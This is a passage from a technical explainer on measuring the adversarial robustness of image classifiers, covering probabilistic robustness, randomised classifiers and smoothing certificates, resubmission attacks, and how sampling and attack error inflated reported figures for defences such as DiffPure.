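The estimates also violate a theorem in the same paper. Noise that may depend on the image can always do at least as much harm as noise that may not, because the second kind is a special case of the first. At 16/255 with $K$ = 7, the estimate was 84.17% for noise that depended on the image and 73.25% for noise that did not. The first estimate must be at least 10.9 points too high.

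Even an exact minimum would cover only changes inside the perturbation set. Wang and colleagues suggest that the mixture's components could represent fog or motion blur, but the limit on how much each pixel value can change excludes most fog and blur. On Tiny ImageNet, a dataset with 200 categories, ResNet-18 kept only 33.78% of its correct classifications under the mildest level of motion blur, well below its estimated minimum of 53.20%.

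The idea may be more useful for an assurance case if the engineer writes down the set of distributions. For example, measurements of a camera might show that its noise is Gaussian, with a standard deviation known to within 10%. For a flat boundary, robustness is lowest at the largest standard deviation in that set, so the result would already allow for the 25-fold rise in rare failures calculated earlier. A reviewer can check this set against the camera data, which is much harder with a set that a neural network's training defines implicitly.

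### Which attacker does each measure describe?

$P$ directly describes only an attack that makes a single draw from the perturbation distribution. Wang and colleagues extend probabilistic robustness to unsophisticated attackers, who try random noise by brute force without optimising it.

The measure describes an attacker who optimises a noise generator in advance and then draws from it blindly, so it poorly represents a brute-force attacker who adds uniform noise to images. On ResNet-18, uniform noise causes failures about 3% of the time. The learned mixture causes them about 24% of the time because it was trained by following the classifier's gradients on labelled images. It also did more damage than one step of PGD from a random start, which left 87% of answers correct. For the brute-force attacker, the true minimum would be a valid lower limit on robustness to one draw, but the estimate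 may not be.

Conditional value-at-risk is easier to interpret. It covers an attacker who can make any change up to $1/\rho$ times more likely but can't choose the change outright. Someone who tampers with a sensor to make its noise worse might be in this position, but an attacker who can edit the image file is not, because they can choose the exact change.

A tolerance of $\rho$ = 0.01 guarantees that an attack has at most a 1% chance of success only if the attack is a single draw of random noise. An image with a failure probability of exactly 1% meets the tolerance, but an attacker who can try fresh noise repeatedly and see the result has a 50% chance of causing an error within 69 attempts and a 95% chance within 299. The chance of success in $k$ attempts is at most $k\rho$, so keeping it below 1% over 100 attempts requires a tolerance of about one in 10,000.

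A probabilistic tolerance doesn't limit the failure rate when an attacker searches for errors. Robey and colleagues' network met the 1% tolerance on 88.55% of CIFAR-10 images, but classified only 0.71% correctly under the PGD attack with the same limit on pixel changes. At least 87.84% of the images must therefore have met the tolerance and still been misclassified under the attack, which is over 99% of the images that met it.

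A stricter tolerance helps little, because random noise moves an input only slightly towards a flat boundary. Robey and colleagues analyse a simple case with a flat boundary and random changes drawn uniformly from a ball. With 3,072 input values, an image meets a tolerance of 1% if the boundary is at least about 4% of the ball's radius away. A tolerance of one in a million requires about 9%, and one in a trillion requires about 13%. An attacker who may use the whole radius can easily cross a boundary that close.

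The same geometry explains a result that Robey and colleagues present as an advantage of their approach. For two classes whose inputs form Gaussian clouds, they compare the error of the best linear classifier under a tolerance with the lowest possible error on unchanged inputs. For any $\rho$ above zero, the difference shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$, but at $\rho$ = 0 it does not shrink. They conclude that the worst-case requirement raises error because it guards against a small set of rare events. If the changes come from chance, accepting that extra error may well be wasteful. But an attacker looks for those rare events, and the tolerance adds almost no error in high dimensions because it no longer requires the boundary to be far from the input.

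## What can be claimed about a classifier that answers at random?

The definitions in the first section assume that a classifier always gives the same answer to the same input. Some classifiers don't, for example because they add fresh noise to every image before classifying it or pick one of several networks at random for each request. For these classifiers, "90% robust accuracy" can mean at least three things, depending on what the attacker knows and how many attempts the attacker gets.

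### Three claims

Let $s$ be the seed, meaning all the random numbers that go into one answer, and let $f(x,s)$ be the answer. The classifier draws a new seed for every request. An attacker who knows the model, but not the next seed, can choose the change that is most likely to cause an error. The chance that this change works is

$$a(x,y)=\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\Pr_s\big[f(x+\delta,s)\neq y\big].$$

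The one-attempt accuracy is the expected accuracy when the attacker fixes the changed input before the classifier draws the seed:

$$A_{\text{one}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[1-a(x,y)\big].$$

The known-draw accuracy applies when the attacker learns the seed first and can choose a different change for each seed:

$$A_{\text{known}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\Pr_s\big[f(x+\delta,s)=y\text{ for every }\delta\in\Delta\big]\Big].$$

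An attacker with $n$ attempts needs only one error. If the classifier draws a new, independent seed each time, the chance of at least one error on a given input is

$$1-\big(1-a(x,y)\big)^n,$$

and the $n$-attempt accuracy $A_n$ is the average of $(1-a)^n$ over the inputs. The attacker gains nothing by varying the change between attempts, because no change has a better chance than $a$.

Suppose a classifier tosses a coin for each answer to choose between two networks. An attacker can fool either network on a given photograph, but no single change fools both. For this photograph, the one-attempt accuracy is 50% and the known-draw accuracy is 0%. An attacker with ten attempts succeeds at least once 99.9% of the time.

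Knowing the seed can only help the attacker, so $A_{\text{known}}$ is never higher than $A_{\text{one}}$. $A_n$ starts at $A_{\text{one}}$ and falls with each further attempt. If attempts are unlimited, $A_n$ approaches the share of inputs on which no change has any chance of working.

Whether an attacker can know the seed depends on the system. Carlini and colleagues accept fresh randomness as a legitimate secret if the attacker is assumed to know its distribution. A secret should be easy to replace and impossible to extract by querying the system. If a classifier adds the same random vector to every output, an attacker can extract the vector by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

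### Attacking the average over draws

Ordinary PGD works badly against a randomised classifier, because the slope it calculates at each step belongs to a seed that the classifier will not use again. Expectation over transformation solves this by attacking the average. At each step, the attacker draws $m$ seeds, calculates the slope of the loss $\ell$ for each one and moves along the mean:

$$g=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\nabla_\delta\,\ell(x+\delta,s_i,y).$$

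Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, describe a defence that applied random transformations to each image. Its creators reported that this made the network much more robust. Other researchers later overcame the defence by using the same transformations in their attack.

A huge number of possible seeds doesn't necessarily help the defender. Carlini and colleagues note that a change to an input that works consistently for a moderate number of seeds will often work for new ones. They also recommend fixing one seed and attacking the resulting deterministic classifier. If that attack fails, it is probably faulty, and its failure against the randomised version is no evidence of robustness. Randomness also makes gradient masking harder to detect. Attacks that work without gradients can normally expose it, but the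 best of them did poorly against randomised models when Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019.

Averaging can also overstate robustness. Suppose the coin-tossing classifier's two networks each have a flat boundary 0.9 from the image, in directions at right angles to each other, and the attacker can make a change of length 1. An attack that starts at the image and follows the average slope moves diagonally between the two directions, so at full length it has moved only 0.71 towards each boundary. It fools neither network, and the measured accuracy is 100%. An attack aimed at one boundary would succeed half of the time.

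*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) proves that this problem is general for random choices among linear classifiers, where PGD is not guaranteed to find a successful change even when one exists. Dbouk and Shanbhag designed an attack called ARC that has this guarantee for linear classifiers. When they used it on neural networks of five designs, the randomised ensembles were more vulnerable than single networks with ordinary adversarial training.

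### Does randomising help?

In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) treat the problem as a game between a classifier and an attacker. The game penalises the attacker either for each input changed or for the size of the changes. They prove that this game has no equilibrium if neither side randomises, because for any classifier, some other classifier does better against the attacker's best attack on it. They also prove that for any deterministic classifier, some random mixture of two classifiers scores better.

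Mixing works because the attacker loses something by changing an input, so adding a second classifier can make existing attacks less profitable without making new ones profitable. Suppose the attacker gains 1 from an error and loses 0.3 by changing an input. A successful attack on a deterministic classifier then gains 0.7 overall. Now suppose the system uses a second classifier, chosen to resist attacks on the first, 20% of the time. An attack on the first classifier gains 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 on average. An attack that fools only the second gains 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, so it isn't worth making.

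The score in the theorem is the error rate minus the attacker's costs, and the advantage of randomising can disappear if attacks cost nothing. Wang and colleagues cite Gnecco Heredia and colleagues (2023) on the role of randomisation. When there are two categories and the attacker gets a single free attempt, a short argument shows that for any randomised classifier, some deterministic classifier is at least as good.

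Suppose that a randomised classifier calls a file malicious with probability $p(x)$. A deterministic rule can replace it by calling the file malicious whenever $p(x)$ exceeds a threshold $t$. An attacker with a malicious file changes it to make $p$ as low as possible. If the lowest value is 0.7, the randomised classifier answers correctly 70% of the time, and the rule answers correctly for every threshold below 0.7, which is 70% of the thresholds between 0 and 1. The same argument applies to harmless files, except that the attacker makes $p$ as high as possible. Averaged over all thresholds, the rules are exactly as accurate under attack as the randomised classifier, so at least one rule must be as accurate or better.

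An 80–20 mixture of two networks yields three deterministic rules: follow the first network, flag a file if either network does, or flag it only if both do. An assessor could test all three. The best one would keep its accuracy against an attacker who retries or knows the seed, because its answers don't depend on a seed. The mixture needs less computation than a rule that uses both networks, since it runs only one for each answer.

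The argument doesn't extend directly to more than two categories. Pinot and colleagues tested their mixture on CIFAR-10, which has ten. They gave a weight of 0.8 to an adversarially trained network and 0.2 to a second network trained on adversarial examples against the first. The attacker knew the weights, so the attack could use the exact average instead of sampling seeds.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training alone | Mixture |
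|---|---|---|
| No attack | 83% | 80% |
| PGD, 0.031 per pixel value | 42% | 55% |
| C&W, length 0.4 | 60% | 60% |
| C&W, length 0.6 | 47% | 57% |
| C&W, length 0.8 | 35% | 53% |

The 55% is a one-attempt accuracy measured with the kind of averaged attack that Dbouk and Shanbhag found unreliable, so the true figure may be lower. The known-draw accuracy must be lower than 55%. If the first network in the mixture is as robust as the one tested alone, it classifies 42% of images correctly under PGD, and it supplies 80% of the answers. The total would then be at most 0.8 × 42% + 20%, or about 54%, even with a perfect second network, and 34% if the second network always failed. Pinot and colleagues acknowledge that their method provides no certificate.

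Earlier work left open whether an equilibrium exists when both sides may randomise. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) proves that approximate equilibria always exist. Neither side then loses anything by committing to a strategy first, as long as it keeps its random draws secret. The result concerns the best possible classifier and attacker, so it does not guarantee the robustness of a mixture that someone has trained.

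### What a smoothing certificate covers

Randomised smoothing uses noise to obtain a proof. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any classifier $f$ and define a new one, $g$, whose answer is the category that $f$ chooses most often when one adds Gaussian noise to the input:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c \Pr\big[f(x+\varepsilon)=c\big],\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2I).$$

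If $f$ chooses the winning category with probability at least $p$, which must be above one half, then the answer of $g$ cannot change within a distance of

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

This is the second section's flat-boundary formula, with $p$ equal to one minus the error rate in noise. Here it is a guarantee and not an approximation, because it concerns the vote and not $f$ itself. Among all classifiers that choose the winning category with probability $p$ around $x$, the one whose vote a change $\delta$ reduces most has a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$. Even for that classifier, the winner's share after the change is

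$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\lVert\delta\rVert/\sigma\big),$$

which stays above one half until $\lVert\delta\rVert$ reaches $R$. With $\sigma$ = 0.25 and $p$ = 0.99, the radius is 0.58.

The proof assumes nothing about $f$, and Cohen and colleagues show that no larger radius can be certified from $p$ alone. The certificate can still be far too cautious for a particular classifier. They construct one whose vote is the same for every input but whose certified radius is close to zero.

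The radii are also small. On ImageNet, the best classifier for a radius of 0.5 had a certified accuracy of 49%, and the best for a radius of 1.0 had 37%. A change of length 1.0 can alter 100 pixels by 25 brightness levels each, or 1,000 pixels by 8. Changing all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 photograph by 8/255 gives a length of 1.74. The best certified accuracy that Cohen and colleagues report on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 1.5 is 14%, so it would be lower at 1.74.

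### The vote that actually runs

Although smoothing uses noise, $g$ is deterministic, so all three accuracies are the same for it. But nobody can calculate $g$ exactly for a neural network. A real system samples some noisy copies of the input and counts the votes, and this sampled classifier answers at random.

To certify an input, Cohen and colleagues' algorithm guesses the winning category from 100 noisy copies, then draws 100,000 new ones and counts how often $f$ returns that category. From this count it calculates a lower confidence bound on $p$ that is too high at most 0.1% of the time. It puts the bound into the formula for $R$, or abstains if the bound is not above one half.

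The number of noisy copies limits the certified radius, however robust the classifier is. If all 100,000 copies get the same answer, the lower bound on $p$ is $0.001^{1/100{,}000}$, or 0.99993, and the radius is 3.81$\sigma$. Cohen and colleagues give the limit as roughly 4$\sigma$, but reaching 4$\sigma$ takes about 218,000 copies, and 5$\sigma$ takes 24 million. With $\sigma$ = 0.25 the limit is 0.95, which is why their certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls from 25% at a radius of 0.75 to zero at 1.0.

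The 0.1% applies to each input separately, so up to about 10 certificates may be false in a test of 10,000 images. This has little effect on the average. A formula in Cohen and colleagues' appendix turns a measured certified accuracy of 42% on 10,000 images into a lower bound of 41.8% with 99.9% confidence. But nobody knows which certificates are false. An assurance case that relies on every certificate being true should divide the 0.1% by 10,000, which lowers the limit on the radius only from 3.81$\sigma$ to 3.60$\sigma$.

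Certifying an ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds, far too long for most systems in use. For everyday predictions, Cohen and colleagues' algorithm can use 100 noisy copies of the photograph, which takes 0.15 seconds. It abstains unless the leading category is clearly ahead of the runner-up. It abstained on 12% of unchanged ImageNet photographs with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000.

An attacker can make the classifier abstain far more often without leaving the certified radius. In the example with a radius of 0.58, a change of length 0.55 can reduce the winner's share of the vote from 99% to 55%. If the other votes go to a single rival, the winner needs 67 votes out of 100 for the classifier to answer, so it abstains about 99% of the time. The certificate is still true, because the winner of the ideal vote hasn't changed, but a car that needs to recognise a stop sign gets no answer.

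If this matters, Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a larger winning margin. By the same argument, the winner's share stays above 80% within a distance of $\sigma(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\Phi^{-1}(0.8))$, and at that share 100 votes almost always produce an answer. In the example, the certified radius falls from 0.58 to 0.37.

The sampled vote can also return a wrong category inside the certified radius of $g$, with a probability of at most 0.1% each time. An attacker who submits the same image 1,000 times could succeed at least once with a probability of up to 63%. The chance is far smaller for most inputs, but the certificate alone doesn't establish that.

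### Noise on a real computer

The proof assumes that the noise and images consist of exact numbers. Computers round numbers, which was Goodfellow's objection to CLEVER, and this rounding can make a certificate false.

The usual 32-bit format stores small numbers in finer steps than large ones. If a value in an image is 0, adding noise gives the noise, with all its fine digits. If the value is 1/255, a noisy result close to zero comes from subtracting one larger number from another, so it can only be a multiple of their coarser step. A classifier that uses the last digits can tell the two images apart in a way that the proof rules out.

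Consider a classifier that answers "cat" if any of the 3,072 noisy values lies within $2^{-10}$ of zero and isn't a multiple of $2^{-32}$, and "dog" otherwise. For a completely black image and noise with $\sigma$ = 0.25, it answers "cat" about 99.97% of the time, so the certified radius is about 0.8. If an attacker raises every value in the image by 1/255, the classifier always answers "dog", even though the change has length 0.22, well within that radius.

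Smoothing is useful because it needs no assumptions about the network, but in 32-bit arithmetic it has to assume that the network ignores the last digits of its input. An ordinary network probably does, and nobody would deliberately train one to exploit them. A safer implementation would round images and noise to the same fixed grid before adding them, so that the sums fall on that grid whatever the image, and calculate the radius for the rounded noise.

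### What retrying does to an average

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a $1-0.99^{100}$, or about 63%, chance of succeeding at least once. But this chance can be very different for classifiers with the same average. The table compares the two ways of reaching a 99% average from the first section, with random seeds instead of random changes, and a third classifier that falls between them.

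| Attempts per input | Every input fails 1% of the time | Half of the inputs fail 2% of the time | 1% of the inputs always fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 10 | 90.4% | 90.9% | 99% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 56.6% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 50% | 99% |

Repeated attempts don't help against the last classifier if the attacker has to use a given input. But an attacker who can start from 100 different files and needs only one to get through also succeeds against it 63% of the time. Anyone making a claim about retries therefore has to state whether the attacker is resubmitting one input or trying new ones. Language models usually sample their answers, so repeated attempts matter for them as well.

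Testing a claim about many attempts takes many draws. The previous section's limit of one failure in 10,000, which gives an attacker with 100 attempts at most a 1% chance of success, takes about 30,000 error-free draws on one changed image to test. The assessor also needs to have found the attacker's best change.

### Fixing the seed

Lucas and colleagues conclude that defences should avoid randomness whenever possible. A randomised classifier gives an advantage to an attacker who repeats the same request, and they call this advantage the "Nag Factor". They propose using the same seed for every request, which removes the advantage by making the classifier deterministic.

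They write the comparison as $p^N\le q$ for a single input, where $p$ is the chance that the randomised classifier answers correctly and $q$ is the accuracy with a fixed seed. This is not true for every input. If $p$ is 0.99 and the fixed seed happens to be one of the 1% that give a wrong answer, then $q$ is 0. The inequality is correct as an average over inputs and seeds:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[p(x)^N\big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[p(x)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{x,s}\big[q(x,s)\big].$$

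For $N$ above 1, the two sides differ only if some inputs have a $p$ strictly between 0 and 1.

To test smoothing, Lucas and colleagues classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image they used, then divided the answers into groups and counted each group as one vote. As the number of attempts grew, the accuracy of the randomised vote fell below that of the fixed-seed version, even with 100 copies per vote and an attacker who didn't change the images.

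Repeated attempts are much of a risk only for images with a close vote. If 60% of the noisy copies get the correct label and the rest go to one rival, a vote of 100 copies returns the wrong label about 1.7% of the time, and an attacker with 100 attempts succeeds with a probability of about 82%. If 80% get the correct label, wrong results are so rare that repetition hardly matters. Lucas and colleagues accepted the most common answer in each group of copies, however narrow its lead. Cohen and colleagues' rule requires 67 of the 100 copies to agree. Under that rule, the 60% image would get a wrong answer less than once in ten million attempts, although the system would abstain on most of them. Part of the loss that Lucas and colleagues measured therefore comes from leaving out abstention.

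Fixing the seed protects against repeated attempts but gives the attacker a fixed target. If the attacker knows the seed, the relevant figure is the known-draw accuracy, which is at most the one-attempt accuracy. Lucas and colleagues acknowledge that smoothing loses its certificate when the seed is fixed and known, because the attacker has to defeat only one set of noise patterns. They argue that the loss is theoretical. When they attacked smoothing with PGD, the randomised and fixed-seed versions were about equally robust once each vote used at least five noisy copies. The two versions also gave almost identical results for a defence that cleans images with an energy-based model, which scores how natural an image looks.

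Lucas and colleagues' third case, DiffPure, fits their argument less well. DiffPure adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic images. The published version had a robust accuracy of 88%. With one fixed seed the accuracy was 67%, with two alternating seeds it was 83%, and with three it matched the original. Lucas and colleagues emphasise that the fixed-seed version keeps 76% of the robustness, but a drop from 88% to 67% doesn't support their claim that removing the randomness doesn't reduce robustness.

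The drop has two possible explanations. A change that works for one noise pattern may fail for another, in which case the randomness does protect against a single attempt. Or the changing noise may only have made it harder for the attack to find a change that works. With only three seeds, an assessor could test which explanation holds by attacking the exact average over all three.

Either way, the 83% holds only for an attacker with one attempt per image. If an attacker prepares images against the seed with 67% accuracy and submits each one twice, one of the two submissions will be classified with that seed, because the seeds alternate. The classifier can then label at most 67% of the images correctly both times.

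*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) proves that one can remove the randomness from a robust randomised classifier, or from a randomised certification procedure, while keeping its performance. Avoiding the loss therefore seems possible in principle, but the DiffPure result shows that fixing one seed is not always enough.

Lucas and colleagues' strongest practical argument is that deterministic classifiers are easier to test. They tested a deterministic defence that hides its gradients by searching slices of one to six dimensions around each image by brute force. The search found 95% of the vulnerable images that any of their methods identified, while a single PGD run found 63%. On an undefended network, a single PGD run found 92%, so the gap on the defended network revealed that its gradients were hidden. This comparison is much harder to interpret if the classifier's answers also change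 from one run to the next.

### Wording the claims

A claim about a randomised classifier should state who draws the seed, when they draw it, and what the attacker sees. If the claim relies on a limit on attempts, something in the system has to enforce it. The accuracies are also uncertain because they come from finite tests and particular attacks, which the next section discusses. The figures below are invented.

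- For one attempt: "The attacker knows the model and the distribution of its seeds, but not the seed for the next request. The attacker may change each pixel value by at most 8/255 and submits each image once. Under the stated attack on the average over seeds, the expected accuracy on the 10,000 test images is 55%. A stronger attack could lower it."
- For a known draw: "The attacker knows the model and the seed before choosing the change, which is at most 8/255 per pixel value. Under the stated attack, repeated separately for each of 20 seeds, the average accuracy on the 10,000 test images is 34%. This figure also applies if the seed leaks or the operator fixes it."
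- For repeated attempts: "The attacker may submit changed versions of the same image up to 100 times, and the system blocks further attempts. Every request uses a new, independent seed. Under the stated attack, we estimate that the system answers all 100 requests correctly for 30% of the 10,000 test images, averaged over seeds. We count an abstention as an error. The claim does not cover an attacker who can switch to a different image."

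## How much of a robust accuracy figure is noise, and how much is the attack?

Suppose a report gives a classifier a robust accuracy of 70%. Different test images would have produced a slightly different figure, and a better attack would have produced a lower one. We can calculate the likely size of the sampling error, but there is no formula for the attack's error, which has exceeded 50 percentage points in published work. Some figures also depend on randomness in the classifier itself and in its training.

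### Sampling error

If a share $a$ of $n$ randomly chosen images survives the attack, the 95% confidence interval is about

$$a \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}.$$

| Images tested | Margin at 70% | Margin at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | ±0.9 points | ±1.0 points |
| 1,000 | ±2.8 points | ±3.1 points |
| 512 | ±4.0 points | ±4.3 points |
| 64 | ±11.2 points | ±12.3 points |

Halving the margin takes four times as many images.

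The formula wrongly gives a margin of zero when no image survives, but the exact bound for rare events still works. *TARO* (2026) attacked two standard defences using 64 images and three trials, and both had a robust accuracy of 0.0%. Even if the trials reused the same images, the true share of images that survive this attack is at most about 4.6%, at 95% confidence. So 64 images are enough to show that a defence has failed, but too few to rank two defences that are a few points apart.

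In published results, testing on a small sample seems to have shifted robust accuracy by about two percentage points. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, ran AutoAttack on several adversarially trained networks, using 512 CIFAR-10 images. One network scored 68.56%, but Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, list it at 66.56% under the same attack. The lower figure presumably comes from the full test set of 10,000 images, since it is impossible on 512, where 340 correct answers make 66.41% and 341 make 66.60%. A second network scored 65.24% on the 512 images and 63.38% in Lee and Kim's list.

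Both differences are well within the four-point margin, but they are in the same direction because the 512 images happen to be slightly easier for these networks than the full set. Testing a new defence on those images and comparing it with results from the full set would favour the new defence by about two points.

### Why the attack's error runs one way

An image counts as robust whenever the attack finds no error, even if one exists. For a classifier that always gives the same answer, the measured robust accuracy $\hat a$ is therefore

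$$\hat a = \overline{W} + e + g,$$

where $\overline{W}$ is the true worst-case share, $e$ is the sampling error and $g$ is the share of tested images on which the attack missed an existing error. The sampling error can be positive or negative, but $g$ can't be negative. A confidence interval covers only $e$. If the interval runs from 69.1% to 70.9%, the upper end is still a valid limit on $\overline{W}$, but the lower end says nothing about it.

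Most attacks start from a random point, and a second start sometimes finds an error that the first one missed. Suppose half of the images are truly robust, 45% fail from any starting point, and the remaining 5% each have a 30% chance of failing per start. One start gives an average score of 53.5%. If the tester uses ten starts and counts an image as robust only if it survives all of them, the average score drops to 50.1%. If the tester averages the ten scores instead, the expected result stays at 53.5% however many starts there are, because averaging reduces the noise but not the overestimate.

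The same rule applies to different attacks. If one attack succeeds on images 1 to 4 out of ten and another on images 3 to 6, each gives a robust accuracy of 60%, but only four images survive both, so the combined figure is 40%. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend taking the worst result for each image and then averaging over images. They add that the strongest attack alone often gives nearly the same figure.

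How large is $g$ in practice? Carlini and colleagues cite earlier work in which the change needed to cause an error was up to 10% smaller when the attack started away from the original image, and they say that ten or more random starts have been effective. A single PGD run can miss far more errors when a network hides its gradients, as in Lucas and colleagues' tests from the previous section.

Lee and Kim report the robust accuracy of six adversarially trained networks under both 20-step PGD and AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks. The AutoAttack figures are 2.6 to 3.9 percentage points lower, which is three or four times the sampling margin for 10,000 images.

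The worst-per-image rule can overstate the one-attempt error rate when the classifier's answers are partly random. If a classifier has a 10% chance of misclassifying each image on each attempt, whatever the attacker does, its one-attempt accuracy is 90%, but about 88% of the images would fail at least once in 20 runs. To support a claim about one attempt, the tester should find the change to each image that gives the highest error rate over many random draws, and then measure the error rate for that change on new draws. Reusing the draws that were used to choose the change would make the classifier look slightly worse than it is.

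### AutoAttack and RobustBench

A developer who chooses the attack, the number of steps and the number of starts can, even unintentionally, choose a weak test. AutoAttack fixes these choices. Its standard version runs four attacks:

- APGD-CE, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size as it raises the loss.
- APGD-T, which does the same but aims at particular wrong answers.
- FAB-T, which looks for the nearest error.
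- Square, which uses random search and no gradients.

RobustBench ranks networks by their AutoAttack results at a fixed radius, so its entries are comparable, while figures from separate papers usually aren't. In Lee and Kim's comparison from March 2023, the three adversarially trained networks with the highest accuracy under AutoAttack for CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, all of the same large design, scored 66.56%, 66.10% and 65.87%. The leading figure changes whenever someone submits a better network, so a report that cites it should also give its date.

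Fixed settings prevent a developer from weakening the attack, but they also keep the attack from adapting to the defence. Carlini and colleagues argue that running existing attacks with default settings is not enough, because those settings were tuned on earlier defences.

AutoAttack has a separate version for classifiers whose outputs are randomised. It runs two forms of APGD and averages the gradient over several random draws at each step. Nie and colleagues found that the standard version sometimes lowered their randomised defence's accuracy more than the randomised version did. They ran both and reported the lower figure.

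*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) found one reason for this weakness. The original code accepts a changed image as soon as the classifier misclassifies it once. The classifier in the example above misclassifies any image 10% of the time, so the code would probably accept a harmless change within seven checks and stop looking for a better one. A corrected version, which tests each candidate 20 times and keeps the one the classifier gets right least often, reduced the measured robust accuracy by up to 10 percentage points.

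### How one defence fell from 71% to 47%

DiffPure, the defence from the previous section, adds noise to an image and then removes it. Attacking it requires the gradient of the whole process. In the original design, the diffusion model removes the noise in 100 small steps, and storing them all takes more memory than a graphics processor has.

Researchers have worked around this problem in different ways. Nie and colleagues, who created DiffPure, used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation instead of storing the steps. Lee and Kim used a surrogate that removes the same amount of noise in 20 larger steps, so it fits in memory. In *ADBM*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) calculated the full gradient by recomputing intermediate results as needed.

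Every test in the table used 512 CIFAR-10 images, a radius of 8/255 and 20 random draws per step. The figure after each ± is the standard deviation between runs.

| Test | Runs | Attack steps | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues: AutoAttack, adjoint | 3 | default | 70.64% ± 0.39 |
| Lee and Kim: PGD, adjoint | 5 | 200 | 74.38% ± 1.03 |
| Lee and Kim: AutoAttack, surrogate | 5 | 100 | 63.60% ± 0.81 |
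| Lee and Kim: PGD, surrogate | 5 | 200 | 46.84% ± 1.44 |
| Lee and Kim: PGD, surrogate, larger classifier | 5 | 200 | 51.13% ± 0.87 |
| Li, Sun and colleagues: PGD, full gradient | 3 | 200 | 45.83% ± 1.27 |

The first four rows describe DiffPure with one classifier, WideResNet-28-10. Robust accuracy falls 23.8 points, from 70.64% to 46.84%. Even if the two studies had drawn their 512 images independently, the 95% margin for the difference would be about ±6 points, so sampling error can explain at most a quarter of the fall.

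In Lee and Kim's own tests, most of it came from how the attack calculates the gradient. The second and fourth rows use the same images, attack, steps and number of draws, and changing only the gradient calculation made a difference of 27.5 points. With a coarser surrogate, robust accuracy rose from 46.84% at 20 steps to 50.12% at 10 and 62.93% at 4. The choice between PGD and AutoAttack made a difference of 16.8 points, although the two also ran for different numbers of steps. *DiffAttack* (2023), a separate attack on DiffPure, reduced the same 70.64% to 46.88%. Two different methods reaching nearly the same result is good evidence that the original figure was too high, but with so few images, agreement to within 0.04 points is luck.

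Nie and colleagues increased the number of random draws until the robust accuracy stopped falling, and they checked that making the steps of the adjoint calculation ten times smaller barely changed the result. Convergence tests like these can show only that more of the same attack wouldn't help. According to later evidence, the robust accuracy they reported was still at least 23 points too high.

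#### What the ± covers

The 1.44 in the fourth row is easy to mistake for the uncertainty of the 46.84%. All five runs used the same 512 images, so it covers only the randomness of the defence and the attack. Let $p_i$ be the chance that image $i$ survives one run, and $\mu$ the average of these chances. The variance of a single run on $n$ newly chosen images splits into two parts:

$$\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{n}=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(p_i)}{n}+\frac{\operatorname{mean}\big[p_i(1-p_i)\big]}{n}.$$

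The left-hand side is (2.2 points)². The last term, the randomness within runs, accounts for (1.44 points)², which leaves about (1.7 points)² for the choice of images. Repeating the test on the same images reduces only the randomness within runs, so the 95% margin is still about ±3.5 points after five runs.

A standard deviation estimated from a few runs is itself uncertain. With three runs, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the estimate.

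#### The remaining five points

Li, Sun and colleagues compared their 45.83% with Lee and Kim's 51.13%, which is for the larger classifier, WideResNet-70-16. Both tests used 200 steps and 20 draws. If the two studies chose their images independently, the margin for the 5.3-point difference is about ±5.6 points, so sampling error could just about explain it. If they used the same images, the only remaining source of error is randomness within runs, which is far too small to explain the difference. The more accurate gradient is a plausible cause in either case, but settling the question would require a comparison on the same images.

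Li, Sun and colleagues also got 45.64% after doubling the number of draws, and 46.16% after then doubling the number of steps. Neither change is distinguishable from noise. Their result is the best estimate in the table of what this type of attack can achieve, but a different type might do better. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue in *DiffHammer* that averaging the gradient over all the random draws can misdirect the attack, much as it did with the two flat boundaries in the previous section, and that testing each image once underestimates the risk from an attacker who resubmits it.

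Kassis and colleagues (2025) conclude more harshly in *DiffBreak* that this kind of defence collapses once the evaluation accounts for randomness and resubmission. The 0.0% in *TARO* comes from their low-frequency attack, which spreads smooth changes over the image, guided by a measure of how similar two images look to people. The attack doesn't use the usual limit on how much each pixel can change, so the 0.0% is not a further fall from the 46%.

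#### The ranking reversed

Nie and colleagues reported that DiffPure was 5.4 points more accurate under attack than the best network of the same design adversarially trained without extra data. By Lee and Kim's figures, it was about 16.5 points behind that network when each defence faced the stronger of their two attacks. The original test had favoured DiffPure because its gradient was harder to calculate.

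Other defences did worse in Lee and Kim's tests. The robust accuracy of GDMP, another diffusion defence, fell from 75.59% to 24.06% when they replaced an approximate gradient with a surrogate. DISCO, which restores each pixel's colour with a small network, fell from 47.18% to zero. SODEF, a defence built on an adversarially trained network, scored 57.76% with the adjoint method and 49.28% with the full gradient. The network without SODEF scored 53.69%, so adding the defence made it less robust.

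### Where to spend the computing time

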